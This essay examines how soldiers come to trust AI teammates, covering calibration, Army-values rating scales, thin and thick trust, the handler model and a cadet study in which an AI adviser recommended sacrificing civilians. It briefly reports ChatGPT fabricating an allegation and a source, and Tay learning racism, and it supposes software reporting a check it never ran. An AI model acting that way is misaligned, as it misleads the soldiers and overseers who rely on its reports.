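# Trust in AI Teammates in the Military and the Standards by Which It Is Judged

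## What it means for a military unit to trust an AI teammate

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sift intelligence reports, propose targets, fly aircraft and help staffs plan operations. Such a system becomes an AI teammate when it has a role in a shared task and the people working with it must anticipate its actions and depend on them. The teammate is often a decision-support system, software that analyses information and recommends an action for a person to accept or reject. Engineers, psychologists and armies have given rather different answers about when that person should accept the recommendation.

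Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness*, imagine a US Army reconnaissance team that has parachuted into contested territory and must report by radio. An AI system recommends an area 500 metres to the north, where the terrain would mask the transmission, and suggests a frequency and an antenna set-up. Later it marks hiding places with a view of the bridge the team is there to watch, and warns that two of them would also suit the enemy as radio repeater sites. If the advice is good, the team can transmit safely after a short walk. If the system's map is out of date, the team may cross half a kilometre of hostile ground for nothing, or run into enemy soldiers.

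The scene was ahead of actual practice. In December 2025, Heininger (2025) still wrote in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, on the US Army's site, that there were "no algorithms in foxholes – yet". But any military unit with an AI teammate would face the same problem as this team.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the willingness to depend on another agent when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, made vulnerability central to their definition and used it to distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to risk bringing any. Two employees may cooperate only because a manager would punish either of them for betraying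 the other.

Trustworthiness is the qualities and record of an agent that justify depending on it. People can misjudge these, so judged trustworthiness, meaning how trustworthy they think the agent is, may be higher or lower than its actual trustworthiness. Diedrich and colleagues think armies should concentrate on trustworthiness because trust is hard to observe directly, while actions and their outcomes can be observed as they accumulate. On their account, the reconnaissance team should walk north if its history with the system gives it reason to.

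Reliance is the observable act of using or following a system, whatever the person feels about it. The team might go north without trusting the advice because the lieutenant has ordered it, or trust the advice but stay put because someone has broken an ankle. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later research still draws on, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In its account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all prevent trust from leading to reliance.

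### Which human qualities a machine can have

According to Mayer and colleagues, people judge one another's trustworthiness mainly by ability, integrity, and benevolence. Ability is skill within some domain, integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and benevolence is a wish to do that person good, apart from any selfish motive. Lee and See proposed performance, process, and purpose as the corresponding bases of trust in automation. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended.

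The idea of ability applies easily to a machine. One can count how often positions the system identified as masked really were masked, though this measures only its performance on that task, not how well it assesses enemy intentions. People also seem to consider ability first. In Muir and Moray's experiments with a simulated process plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

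Integrity applies in part to an AI teammate. Testers can check whether a system keeps to a rule, and users can decide whether they find the rule acceptable. But Mayer and colleagues also counted a sense of justice as evidence of a person's integrity, and that does not apply to an AI system.

Of the bases of trust, benevolence is the hardest to apply to an AI teammate. Lee and See argued that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers, so a soldier who trusts its good will is trusting the people who built and issued it. They added that users still tend to attribute motives to a machine as it takes on human features such as speech. They had autopilots and plant controllers in mind, and a system that converses in full sentences encourages this tendency much more strongly. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust raises the same difficulty, since it applies to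 a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition.

In an army, trust also depends on whom the AI is benevolent towards. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that soldiers may distrust an AI system that performs well, because it acts on more information than they have and its goals diverge from theirs as a result. For example, it might recommend a position 500 metres north that serves the brigade's plan better than it serves the six soldiers who have to walk there, and a more accurate terrain model would not ease their worry about that.

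In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers should start by thinking of themselves as handlers, as they would with a working dog, which places the AI somewhere between tool and comrade. Wood grants that the analogy has limits, but it is attractive because it allows for a partner whose workings remain opaque while leaving the human clearly responsible for the outcome.

### Too much trust and too little

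Calibrated trust matches what a system can and cannot do. When people trust a system beyond its capability, the result is usually automation bias, in which they follow its advice when it is wrong or miss a problem because it gave no warning. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. When people trust a system too little, they reject correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Operators in some paper mills similarly rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

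To compare the two errors, suppose a system advises on 100 routes and is right about 90. It is right about 78 of the 80 routes that cross open ground, but only 12 of the 20 that cross broken, wooded ground. A team working alone is right 75% of the time on either kind of ground.

| How the team uses the advice | Open ground (80 routes) | Broken ground (20 routes) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
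| Always follows it | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Never follows it, decides alone | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Follows it on open ground only | 78 | 15 | 93 |

The team that always follows makes ten mistakes, all of them cases of automation bias. The team that decides alone makes 25. If its errors are unrelated to the machine's, the machine had the right answer in 22 or 23 of those cases, and algorithm aversion accounts for those mistakes. The selective team does best, but only because it knows where the system fails. A team that knew only the overall figure of 90 per cent, followed nine recommendations in ten and ignored the tenth at random would average 88.5 correct decisions, fewer than the team that always follows. It would lack what Lee and See call specificity, meaning trust that attaches to particular functions and conditions instead of to the system as a whole.

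Good calibration does not always improve a team's results. If the team were also right on only 12 of the 20 wooded routes, switching to its own judgement there would not increase the number it got right. The National Academies cite research showing that calibration makes no difference to the outcome when person and machine do well and badly on the same cases. The table also treats all mistakes alike, but a patrol would not, because a needless detour takes an hour while a route into an ambush may get the patrol killed.

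Telling users how reliable a system is seems to change their behaviour. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 2008 defence study of a combat identification aid, in which participants who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not. Trust that matches a system's reliability can also stop matching it over time. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, warn military readers about behavioural adaptation, people's tendency to take more risks with equipment they believe is safe. For instance, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front.

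### What is particular to a military team

Many civilians depend on imperfect machines, but a military team does so while an enemy is trying to make the machine fail. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) note in *Trusted Partners* that an adversary can pollute a learning system's training data or feed it inputs designed to trick it, so peacetime tests may make the system look more reliable than it would be in combat. Its errors can also kill members of the team and people who have no part in the fighting.

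The U.S. Army's doctrine on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), describes an approach called mission command. A commander states the purpose of an operation and the result wanted, and subordinates decide how to achieve it as the situation changes. Mutual trust is one of the approach's seven principles, along with competence, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The manual defines mutual trust as shared confidence among commanders, subordinates and partners that they can rely on one another and that each is competent. Unlike an engineering standard of reliability, it also treats trust as a result of upholding the Army values, such as loyalty and integrity, and says soldiers must see those values in action before they become a basis for trust.

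An AI system fits this scheme awkwardly because the trust is meant to be mutual. A lieutenant who believes the colonel will back a decision shows more initiative. Software does not respond to trust this way, although Diedrich and colleagues identify a functional counterpart. An AI's recommendation may depend on a forecast of what the humans will do next, and it fails if they do something else. When units change hands quickly in large-scale combat, the U.S. Army expects commanders to assume that new teams have a basic level of competence, because they share common schooling and doctrine. A newly issued algorithm has no such shared background. Trust in it rests instead on assurance, the testing, documentation and review by which an institution shows that a system is fit for use, and the soldier in the field has to take that largely on faith. Institutions can misplace trust too. Christianson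 and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 Max crashes partly to a manufacturer and a regulator that trusted flight-control software too readily.

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, are optimistic that AI can fit into mission command. They think a soldier could one day state an objective, its purpose and its limits to an autonomous swarm much as to a subordinate, provided that the soldier and the algorithm share enough reference points for the words to mean the same thing to both. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. The Army treats the matter as open. *Mission Command*, a list of research questions from the US Army Transformation and Training Command, includes the question of what risks AI introduces into trust between senior and subordinate commanders. One worry is that AI gives every level of command the same live picture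 at once, which may tempt a general to run a platoon directly.

The US Army holds that commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it. Konaev and colleagues report that the US Defense Department's ethical principles apply the same rule to machines, making humans responsible for the development, use and outcomes of AI systems. Wood observes that deaths from a machine's unpredictable action could amount to war crimes if the combatants using it had not taken due care. So "the system recommended it" is a weak defence, and an officer has reason to ask more of a machine than of a human colleague. An experiment that Lee and See review is consistent with this. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump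 in both conditions, but participants' decision to delegate depended more closely on trust when they thought the partner was a machine. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but not with a machine.

### Three ways to measure trust

Much of the disagreement between studies of military AI comes from how they measure trust. In questionnaires, people rate a system, or AI in general, on a scale. In choice experiments, people read about imaginary systems that differ in features such as accuracy and human supervision, then choose which one they would trust or accept. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. In behavioural studies, researchers observe what people do when they use a system, as when West Point cadets identified aircraft with a machine's advice. Some laboratories also record brain activity or facial expressions.

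These methods measure different things. A questionnaire records an attitude, and its wording affects the result. Two published scales for trust in automation, one from 2000 and one from 2017, are only weakly related to each other. A choice between descriptions shows which features people value, but respondents risk nothing by choosing and never see the system fail. Behaviour has consequences, at least within the exercise, but it depends on orders, fatigue, time pressure and the lack of any alternative as well as on trust.

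Studies have found this mismatch. Lee and See cite a 2002 study in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

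Researchers have often overlooked the difference between trust and reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy a tool is and recording how much users rely on it. This is a serious flaw in a military setting, because a soldier who was ordered to follow a machine would be scored as trusting it.

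### Performance or values

One standard for trusting a military AI is performance. Konaev and colleagues define trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. The rival standard is conformity with values, meaning that the system behaves as a member of the unit should. Diedrich and colleagues hold that competence matters only within the limits set by the Army's values. In their example, a skilled platoon leader loses trust by accomplishing the mission at the expense of the platoon's own members. They propose applying the same test to machines.

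Wood describes this contrast using terms from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Performance trust concerns whether an agent is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. People mostly look for reliability and capability in machines. But a targeting system might find and strike vehicles very reliably without accounting for the civilians beside them, while another might strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint. There is no good way to rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness. Trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while a regular unit fighting an equally strong enemy would be glad to have it.

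A sceptic could argue that restraint is just another kind of performance, and this seems right for any rule that someone thought of in advance. Developers can write "do not strike when civilians are within this distance" into the specification and test for it, without needing moral language. But mission command exists because no plan covers every possibility, and armies teach soldiers values partly to guide their conduct in situations their orders don't cover. It is unsettled whether a machine can have anything that plays this role, and whether the soldiers beside it care. If they care only about performance, they should choose whichever system gets more answers right, regardless of who supervises it or how it treats the unit. Soldiers turning down the more effective system would be evidence that they care about more than performance.

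## Judging a machine by the US Army's values

Diedrich and colleagues, who imagined the reconnaissance team and the advice to walk 500 metres north, make the fullest case for judging a machine the way soldiers judge one another. Soldiers can't observe a comrade's thoughts, so they decide whether the comrade deserves trust by comparing what the comrade does in ordinary tasks with the Army's written values. Diedrich and colleagues think the same method works on a machine, so soldiers could tell whether a system is trustworthy without an engineer explaining how it works.

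The argument is that an AI system that takes part in mission command has to earn trust as soldiers do, through its conduct over time. In the Army, conduct earns trust when it fits the Army's values, and research on recruits has found that observers can recognise and score such conduct. The argument then extends to machines, which also behave in ways that fit or break the values, so soldiers can observe a machine's trustworthiness and trainers can try to improve it. This step from recruits to machines is the most doubtful, because the research behind the earlier steps is all about people.

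### The Values, the Warrior Ethos and the Army Ethic

An ethos code is an armed force's written statement of the values and conduct it expects of its members. The US Army adopted seven Army Values in the 1990s: Loyalty, Duty, Respect, Selfless Service, Honor, Integrity and Personal Courage. The Warrior Ethos adds four promises: always to put the mission first, and never to accept defeat, quit or leave a fallen comrade behind. Other forces have their own codes, and Diedrich and colleagues expect a machine to be judged by a different standard in each.

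Recruits can hardly avoid the Values. *Assessing Army Values in New Soldiers* (Muraca-Grabowski, 2015) describes posters of them on barracks walls and dog tags stamped with all seven. The 2010 basic training programme set aside 10.1 hours to teach the Values in class, about twice the time it gave to detecting and dealing with improvised bombs. To graduate, recruits must show that they understand and accept the Values and are ready to live by them.

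The Army Ethic is a looser body of laws, values and beliefs that includes the Army Values and the various creeds. For a long time the Army had no agreed statement of it. General Raymond Odierno, then chief of staff, called this an omission in doctrine in his foreword to *The Army Ethic White Paper* (2014), published by the Center for the Army Profession and Ethic. The Center wanted an Ethic that explained why soldiers act morally, and worried that without one, "legalistic, rules-based" reasoning would dominate their decisions. So the Army wants its soldiers to behave correctly for the right reasons, which is hard to check in a person or a machine by looking only at behaviour.

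### How recruits rate one another

The Army regularly asks soldiers to judge their peers. It asks recruits in their first months whether they would trust a particular comrade to do the job in a combat zone. Elliott and Dykhuis (2024) report that the Officer Candidate School, a 12-week course for enlisted soldiers who want to become officers, adopted a blunter version, "Would you go to war with this person". Candidates must get at least a "satisfactory" on half of their peer evaluations to graduate.

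Questions like these leave each rater to decide what counts. A behaviourally anchored rating scale reduces that freedom by describing behaviour that fits each score. Toumbeva, Diedrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Character in Army Initial Entry Training*, built one for a battalion at Fort Benning. They asked groups of drill sergeants how and when recruits show each value in basic training, then wrote about five examples of behaviour for each of three levels (below, at and above standard). On Integrity, a recruit who smuggles food out of the dining hall is below standard. A recruit at standard generally makes the right ethical choice, but perhaps only because a drill sergeant is in the room. One above standard makes it even under extreme pressure and regardless of context.

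Toumbeva also led a 2019 study from the same project, which followed recruits through basic training. Diedrich and colleagues quote some of the descriptions that mark points on its rating scales. The Respect scale runs from "fails to use proper titles" to "treats everyone the same and as one would want to be treated". On the Duty scale, a poor recruit is "unprepared for upcoming tasks" and a good one "efficiently accomplishes assigned tasks". On the Integrity scale, a recruit at the bottom "lies, steals, and cheats", and one near the top "is honest even in the face of consequences".

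The study found that recruits whose peers rated them higher on the Values were also trusted more and did better on questions about ethical dilemmas. In an example question from the 2018 paper, a soldier in the unit is disrespectful and not a team player. The highest-scoring response is to keep an open mind and give her chances to do better, and the lowest-scoring is to resolve never to help her. Recruits also tended to improve on the Values over the course, helped by discussion and peer feedback.

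This is decent evidence that soldiers connect values with trust, though Diedrich and colleagues don't say how strong the connection was. But the same recruits probably supplied both ratings, and those who liked a comrade may simply have rated that comrade higher on everything. Diedrich and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of aspiring officers in which peers who thought someone incompetent tended to rate that person poorly on character and trust too. Perceived competence seems to affect judgements of character, and this could happen just as easily when soldiers rate a machine. They might rate a system as loyal because it kept giving good directions.

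Muraca-Grabowski had other problems with an earlier set of scales. Ninety recruits in the ninth week of a ten-week course gave 106 examples of behaviour that fitted or broke the Values. None of the examples was specific to Honor, because the Army defines Honor as living up to the Values and the recruits couldn't separate it from the other six. They also couldn't say whether a recruit who keeps quiet about a friend's wrongdoing is showing loyalty to the friend or disloyalty to the drill sergeant.

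Raters can at least learn to agree with one another. *Beyond Happy Hour* (Phillips, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 15 years of using such scales in the US armed forces, mostly to assess decision-making. After an hour of training, the researchers' raters reached an agreement score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. They add that each new scale needs its own validation, so good results with recruits don't automatically apply to an AI system.

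### Reading a machine's conduct

Diedrich and colleagues call the small daily events in which soldiers reveal their values "microexperiences." A recruit who follows the safety rules on the rifle range shows Duty, and one who helps the others over an obstacle shows an unwillingness to leave a comrade behind. The researchers then argue that machines give off similar signs, starting with about the simplest machine possible.

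Diedrich and colleagues take their example from a 1984 thought experiment by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Two small vehicles each have two light sensors at the front and two motors driving the rear wheels. In the first vehicle, each sensor feeds the motor on its own side. A light on the left makes the left motor run faster, so the vehicle swings right, away from the light. In the second, the wires cross over, so the vehicle turns towards the light and rams it. Braitenberg remarked that an onlooker would call the first vehicle a coward. Diedrich and colleagues say the second shows behaviour consistent with Personal Courage and, if its mission is to destroy the light, with putting the mission first. Their point is that an observer can see this behaviour even though neither vehicle contains anything that represents courage.

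Diedrich and colleagues next apply the values to a phone's navigation app. If it steers a driver around heavy traffic to a conference centre, it behaves as though it will never quit. If it tells a driver who is lost in a car park to "proceed to the route", it has arguably failed in its Duty and left a comrade behind. They also judge the driver, who puts food before the mission by stopping to eat. The examples are probably meant to be a little playful, but the authors are serious about judging the driver too, since on their theory the machine should also build up a record of how far it can depend on the people.

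The case of ChatGPT is more convincing. In 2023, a researcher asked it for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, with quotations from sources as evidence. Three of its five results were wrong. In one, it accused a real scholar, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Diedrich and colleagues call its Duty murky because it produced a list that was partly right. They say it failed on Integrity because it made a false allegation and fabricated the evidence.

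Judging the system by values here reveals a problem that an error count would miss. The system scored two out of five for accuracy. It would have scored the same if the three wrong answers had been misspelt names, but no one would think that equally bad. Still, the lowest rating on the Integrity scale is described as "lies, steals, and cheats", and a lie normally requires an intention to deceive. Diedrich and colleagues score the fabrication without considering intention.

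They treat an AI detector for schools the same way. In a newspaper's test with high-school students, the detector got more than half of the cases wrong and falsely accused one student of cheating, which they read as a lapse in Respect. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users to make racist remarks, to show that an AI's record can get worse.

If all this is right, the Army could train human-machine teams with methods it already uses on people, such as feedback after exercises. Diedrich and colleagues describe a study of young officers in training. During land navigation and room clearing, some had instructors who acted as mentors, while others had more authoritarian instructors. The group with mentors later did better in mock negotiations with a local leader. Nobody had used the different styles to teach negotiation, but the trainees had picked up tact by watching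 their instructors. Diedrich and colleagues "thankfully yield" to AI researchers on how to build a machine that learns from such experiences.

### One recommendation, rated

Diedrich and colleagues suggest that a reconnaissance team might see Duty and Loyalty in an AI system whose advice helps the team. The table below uses made-up details to illustrate how a fuller rating might look on the three-level scale from basic training. In the example, the system recommends sending the radio report from a site 500 metres north and adds, unprompted, that its map is eight months old. When the lieutenant replies that one soldier has a broken ankle, the system offers a nearer site where the terrain hides the transmission less well.

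| Value | What the team can observe | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A usable site, frequency and antenna set-up arrive before the report is due | At standard |
| Integrity | The system mentions the age of its map, which makes the team less likely to accept its advice | Above standard |
| Respect | It takes the lieutenant's news into account and changes the plan | At standard |
| Loyalty | The nearer site spares the injured soldier but puts the brigade's report at more risk | Depends on whether the system owes loyalty to the team or the brigade |
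| Selfless Service | The system gives nothing up | No rating |
| Personal Courage | The system faces no danger | No rating |
| Honor | Nothing beyond what the other rows show | No separate rating |

The Duty rating is a performance rating, and a tester could get it by counting usable sites. The Integrity row is more useful because it covers whether the system discloses gaps in its information. A team about to cross hostile ground would badly want to know that, and a test that checked only whether the recommended sites were good would not reveal it. A list of values is a reasonable way to remind testers to check.

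Suppose, though, that the system attaches the same warning to every recommendation, even when its map is only a day old. On this one mission, the team would see the same behaviour and give the same rating. It would need several missions, some with fresh maps, to find out that the warning appears regardless of the map's age. This supports Diedrich and colleagues' insistence on a history of conduct over any single act, but a team that received the system last week would have little history to judge.

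Loyalty gets no clear rating for the same reason that it confused Muraca-Grabowski's recruits. The Warrior Ethos contains the same conflict, since a team with an injured soldier may have to choose between putting the mission first and not leaving a comrade behind. Toumbeva and colleagues expected such conflicts and wrote their dilemmas to call on several Values at once. In their account, character allows a soldier to weigh the Values against one another in a particular situation. Separate scores for each Value don't capture that weighing. A machine's designers may also have fixed the weights long before the mission, for a different sort of mission.

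### What conduct can prove

Diedrich and colleagues call their theory empirically testable, but they report no experiment in which soldiers worked with an AI system. A reasonable test would give squads two equally accurate systems, only one of which reports its uncertainty. If soldiers agreed with one another when rating each system on the Values, and those ratings predicted which system's advice the squads took, the theory would have some support. Experiments on machines that behave unethically come closer to such a test than anything in their 2023 paper.

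The theory could easily fail this test. *How and why humans trust*, a 2023 meta-analysis that Diedrich and colleagues cite, pooled studies of how much superiors trust their subordinates. Trust correlated at 0.58 with the subordinate's reliability, 0.38 with performance and 0.35 with trustworthiness. Taken alone, reliability would account for about a third of the variation in trust, and trustworthiness for about an eighth. Everybody agrees that people have characters, so it would be odd if character counted for more when the subordinate was software.

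The light-seeking vehicle rams the light because of two crossed wires, and it has nothing to lose. Diedrich and colleagues also give a parachute jump as a simple example of Personal Courage in soldiers. That interpretation is sound because everyone watching knows that the soldier can feel fear and can die. What observers can conclude from the same behaviour therefore depends on what they already know about the agent. Soldiers already have this knowledge about one another, but not about a machine. They would probably have to get it from engineers who had looked inside, a step the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

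A related worry is that raters may misjudge AI systems that write fluently. Muraca-Grabowski wanted a scale that could tell a soldier who lives the Values from one who merely knows them or agrees with them. A language model can easily know the Values, and it gives up nothing when it uses proper titles, apologises or expresses doubt, which are the signs a rater looks for. The Army has met this problem in people, as the Integrity anchor about recruits who behave well while the drill sergeant is present shows. Part of its solution is to ask the other recruits, who share a barracks with the person and see what happens after the sergeant leaves. An AI system has no barracks mates to ask, so testers would have to create situations in which it had no sign that anyone was checking.

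Microexperiences are also informative only if conduct carries over from one task to another. A recruit who is careless with a rifle on the range may well be careless on patrol, because the same habits affect both. But an app that is very good at avoiding traffic may be useless in a car park. The advisory system in the earlier example was right far more often on open ground than in the woods, so it had no general trait of dependability for microexperiences to reveal.

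Diedrich and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. Nobody can verify a lieutenant's inner courage either, so people rely on what the lieutenant has done, and in what circumstances, over months and years. They advise studying the situation someone is in before trying to work out what is in their mind. Phillips and colleagues defend rating scales for soldiers on similar grounds. Diedrich and colleagues also emphasize a remark by the student whom the AI detector falsely accused, who said she was glad to have a good relationship with her teachers. The teachers could weigh the machine's one accusation against everything they already knew about her.

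This is a convincing reply to anyone who demands proof of a machine's inner virtue before using it, since people don't meet that standard themselves. It is a weaker answer to the worry about carry-over, and it assumes that the agent with the good record is still the same agent. That is a reasonable assumption about a lieutenant who was brave last year, but a software update can change a system's behaviour overnight while its name and screen stay the same. Soldiers would need at least a separate record for each version of the system, and with frequent updates each record would be short.

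### Relying on a machine without trusting it

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, had already distinguished two types of trust that the 2023 proposal partly blurs. One type depends only on whether the other party is predictable and reliable, and it suits any artefact. The other, as summarised in *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card on military AI ethics, depends on understanding the other party's values, beliefs and dispositions. In slides for a talk on the subject, Roff and Danks call these thin and thick trust. A soldier with thin trust knows what the other party will do, at least in familiar conditions, while one with thick trust also knows why and can work out what it will do in new conditions.

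Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment. A rifle fires for purely mechanical reasons, and it is enough that it fires. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, because the battlefield changes quickly and training can't cover everything. Roff and Danks wrote about autonomous weapons that would choose and engage targets without an operator, recognise changes in their surroundings and plan ahead. Thin trust in such a weapon is hard to achieve because it may do something new even in a familiar place. Thick trust is also hard, because the weapon has no human beliefs or desires from which a soldier could predict its next move. Roff and Danks concluded that greater autonomy paradoxically leads to less trust, at least for systems in the near future.

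Diedrich and colleagues agree with Roff and Danks that trust needs more than predictability, but they disagree about whether watching a machine can provide the rest. On Roff and Danks's account, a machine's long record of good conduct helps people predict what it will do in similar situations. The reconnaissance team can't use that record to predict how the system will behave when, say, refugees start crossing the bridge the team is watching. A human scout's record would help, because the team could use it to infer what the scout cares about, and from that what the scout would do.

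A language model complicates this picture a little, because it can give its reasons in words if asked. Wood doubts that explanations solve the problem, because they help only if users already trust the system and its explanations. A system that explains everything will sometimes give an explanation that users can see is wrong, and that may damage trust more than giving no explanation.

Some people go further and hold that we can rely on machines but never trust them. They argue that trust involves the possibility of betrayal, and that only an agent with motives and obligations can betray someone. A machine has neither, so it can fail a soldier but not betray him, just as a rope that snaps has not betrayed the climber. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, avoids this difficulty by defining trust in AI as holding certain expectations of a system's behaviour, without reference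 to its intentions or morality. If willingness to depend on a machine is enough for trust, soldiers can trust one.

The objection is partly about a word, but it also has a practical side after a failure. Diedrich and colleagues cite research showing that trust is harder to repair after a breach of integrity, especially when people blame the individual rather than the situation. A soldier who lies about having checked a route may lose the team's trust for good. If software reports a check it never made, nobody inside it can feel ashamed or make amends, and an apology on the screen is only more output. But engineers may be able to find and remove the fault, which no one can do with a person who lies. Soldiers who think of the system as a disloyal comrade may refuse to use it after the repair, while those who think of it as equipment may forgive it too quickly.

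### Handlers and dogs

In July 2026, Wood proposed that soldiers should think of themselves as handlers. The proposal also starts from the system's opacity, and it puts the burden on a human. Wood agrees with Diedrich and colleagues that trust doesn't require seeing the inner workings, since people are opaque to one another too. An opaque system that passed every test and always held back when targets were unclear could reasonably count as capable, reliable and even, with some awkwardness, ethical. Wood does not extend this reasoning to sincerity. Programmers can make a system give the cues of sincerity, but a handler who knows that they are programmed may not accept them as genuine.

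Wood relies on familiarity instead of transparency. A tank commander can sense that something is wrong with the vehicle without being able to say what, and Wood wants handlers to develop the same feel for an AI system. To do so, they would start working with the system while it is still in training, see what data it learns from and which mistakes it makes, and try hard to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would decide whether using it there was lawful. The handler would also have to halt a strike that put too many civilians at risk, and afterwards would help the technicians find out what had gone wrong.

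Wood offers this as a sketch, and like the 2023 theory it has no experimental support. It would be hard to apply when an army buys a finished model from a company, because a sergeant can't watch it being trained, and Wood says that nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey. Familiarity may also build a handler's confidence faster than their skill. Wood writes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that the owners are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do. That hardly matters with a pet, but in someone handling weapons it would likely lead to automation bias.

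Everyone in this debate mentions military working dogs. Diedrich and colleagues remark once, in passing, that dogs show armies already work successfully with another kind of intelligence, so AI could join mission command as well. Wood uses dogs to make nearly the opposite point about where trust belongs. A combat assault dog is well trained and usually dependable, but it is opaque and sometimes disobeys, so the army pairs it with a handler who knows it well and answers for it. Roff and Danks think ordinary soldiers lack the knowledge that thick trust requires, and they list a specialised handler as one possible way round the problem. They also suggest training the weapon with the full unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, and changing how armies develop and buy such systems so that everyone involved understands them. They suspect that all of these measures may be needed together.

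The dog comparison works better as Wood uses it. No one rates a dog on Honor, and the rest of the patrol doesn't need to understand the animal because they can trust the handler's judgement of it. But a dog, unlike Braitenberg's vehicle, can be frightened and hurt, so it is at least not silly to call a dog brave when it goes forward under fire.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison between dogs and AI has limits. A dog makes mistakes because it is afraid or overexcited, and the mistake is usually limited to that dog on that day. An AI system goes wrong because of a programming error, jamming or corrupted training data, and if it is networked, the same mistake can appear on many machines at once. The handler therefore has to watch for different signs. Attachment to the machine is also a danger. Wood cites a report from more than 15 years ago in which one bomb-disposal soldier brought a wrecked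 robot to the repair shop in tears and asked whether the staff could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Armies buy these machines partly so that soldiers don't have to take such risks. Wood suggests letting a handler keep the same AI program as it moves between robot bodies, so that the bodies remain expendable.

Under Diedrich and colleagues' theory, all six soldiers in the reconnaissance team observe the system and can write down what they see for the next team. Under Wood's, one soldier, the handler, has trained with the system and advises the lieutenant on whether to believe it in a particular case. The handler might well catch an error that no rating scale would reveal. But if the handler is the one with the broken ankle and has to be left at the hide site, the other five go north with a system that none of them knows well.

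## When an AI teammate acts or advises unethically

Diedrich and colleagues' rating scales and Wood's handlers both depend on soldiers noticing when a machine behaves badly and then trusting it less. Researchers cannot let a real weapon do wrong to see how its unit reacts, so they have tested this idea with simulations, invented stories and interviews. Some recruited cadets or pilots, while others studied people in general.

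### A robot's advice about who should die

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave 62 US military cadets an adviser called SIEMA (Socially Intelligent and Ethical Mission Assistant). The cadets were 19 years old on average and were taking a course in military strategy. Over three months of simulated command work, SIEMA helped them gather intelligence, check targets and assess threats. Forty-one cadets were randomly assigned a robot head with a humanlike face, which sat beside the mission displays, and the other 21 were assigned a human who did the same job.

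After their last simulation, the cadets read about a conventional war between unnamed countries and chose one of five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians.

| Option | Approximate deaths | SIEMA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every soldier dies and every civilian lives | 6 million | Second recommendation |
| 2. Most of the soldiers die and most of the civilians live | 6 million | |
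| 3. The two groups share the deaths evenly | 5 million | |
| 4. Most of the civilians die and most of the soldiers live | 5 million | |
| 5. Every civilian dies and every soldier lives | 4 million | First recommendation |

The option with the fewest total deaths sacrificed every civilian, so cadets couldn't minimise both total deaths and civilian deaths. Each cadet chose three times, first without advice, then after a written message from SIEMA recommending the option with the fewest total deaths, and finally after another message recommending the option with the fewest civilian deaths, even though more soldiers would die.

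After the first message, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21). The median choice moved from sacrificing most of the soldiers to the balanced option, so the typical cadet moved towards the recommendation without accepting it. After the second message, 28 of those 30 changed again and six other cadets changed for the first time, all towards sparing civilians.

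*Robots in the moral loop* calls this a "moral rebound", in which people comply at first, then reassert their own norms when they hear a contrary recommendation. Sixteen of the 30 returned to exactly the option they had started with. The other 14 ended on a different one, which the paper describes as a lasting change. But only one cadet in the whole study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, and 19 finished less willing. So at least 13 of the 14 moved past their starting point in the direction of the second message, and the first message had almost no lasting effect.

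That overshoot is hard to explain as a rebound, because people returning to their own values would stop where they began. Cadets seem to have at least partly followed whichever advice came last, although having to explain their choices may also have made some of them think harder about the civilians. The study can't separate these explanations, because every cadet received the two messages in the same order and no group answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answer only because they were asked again.

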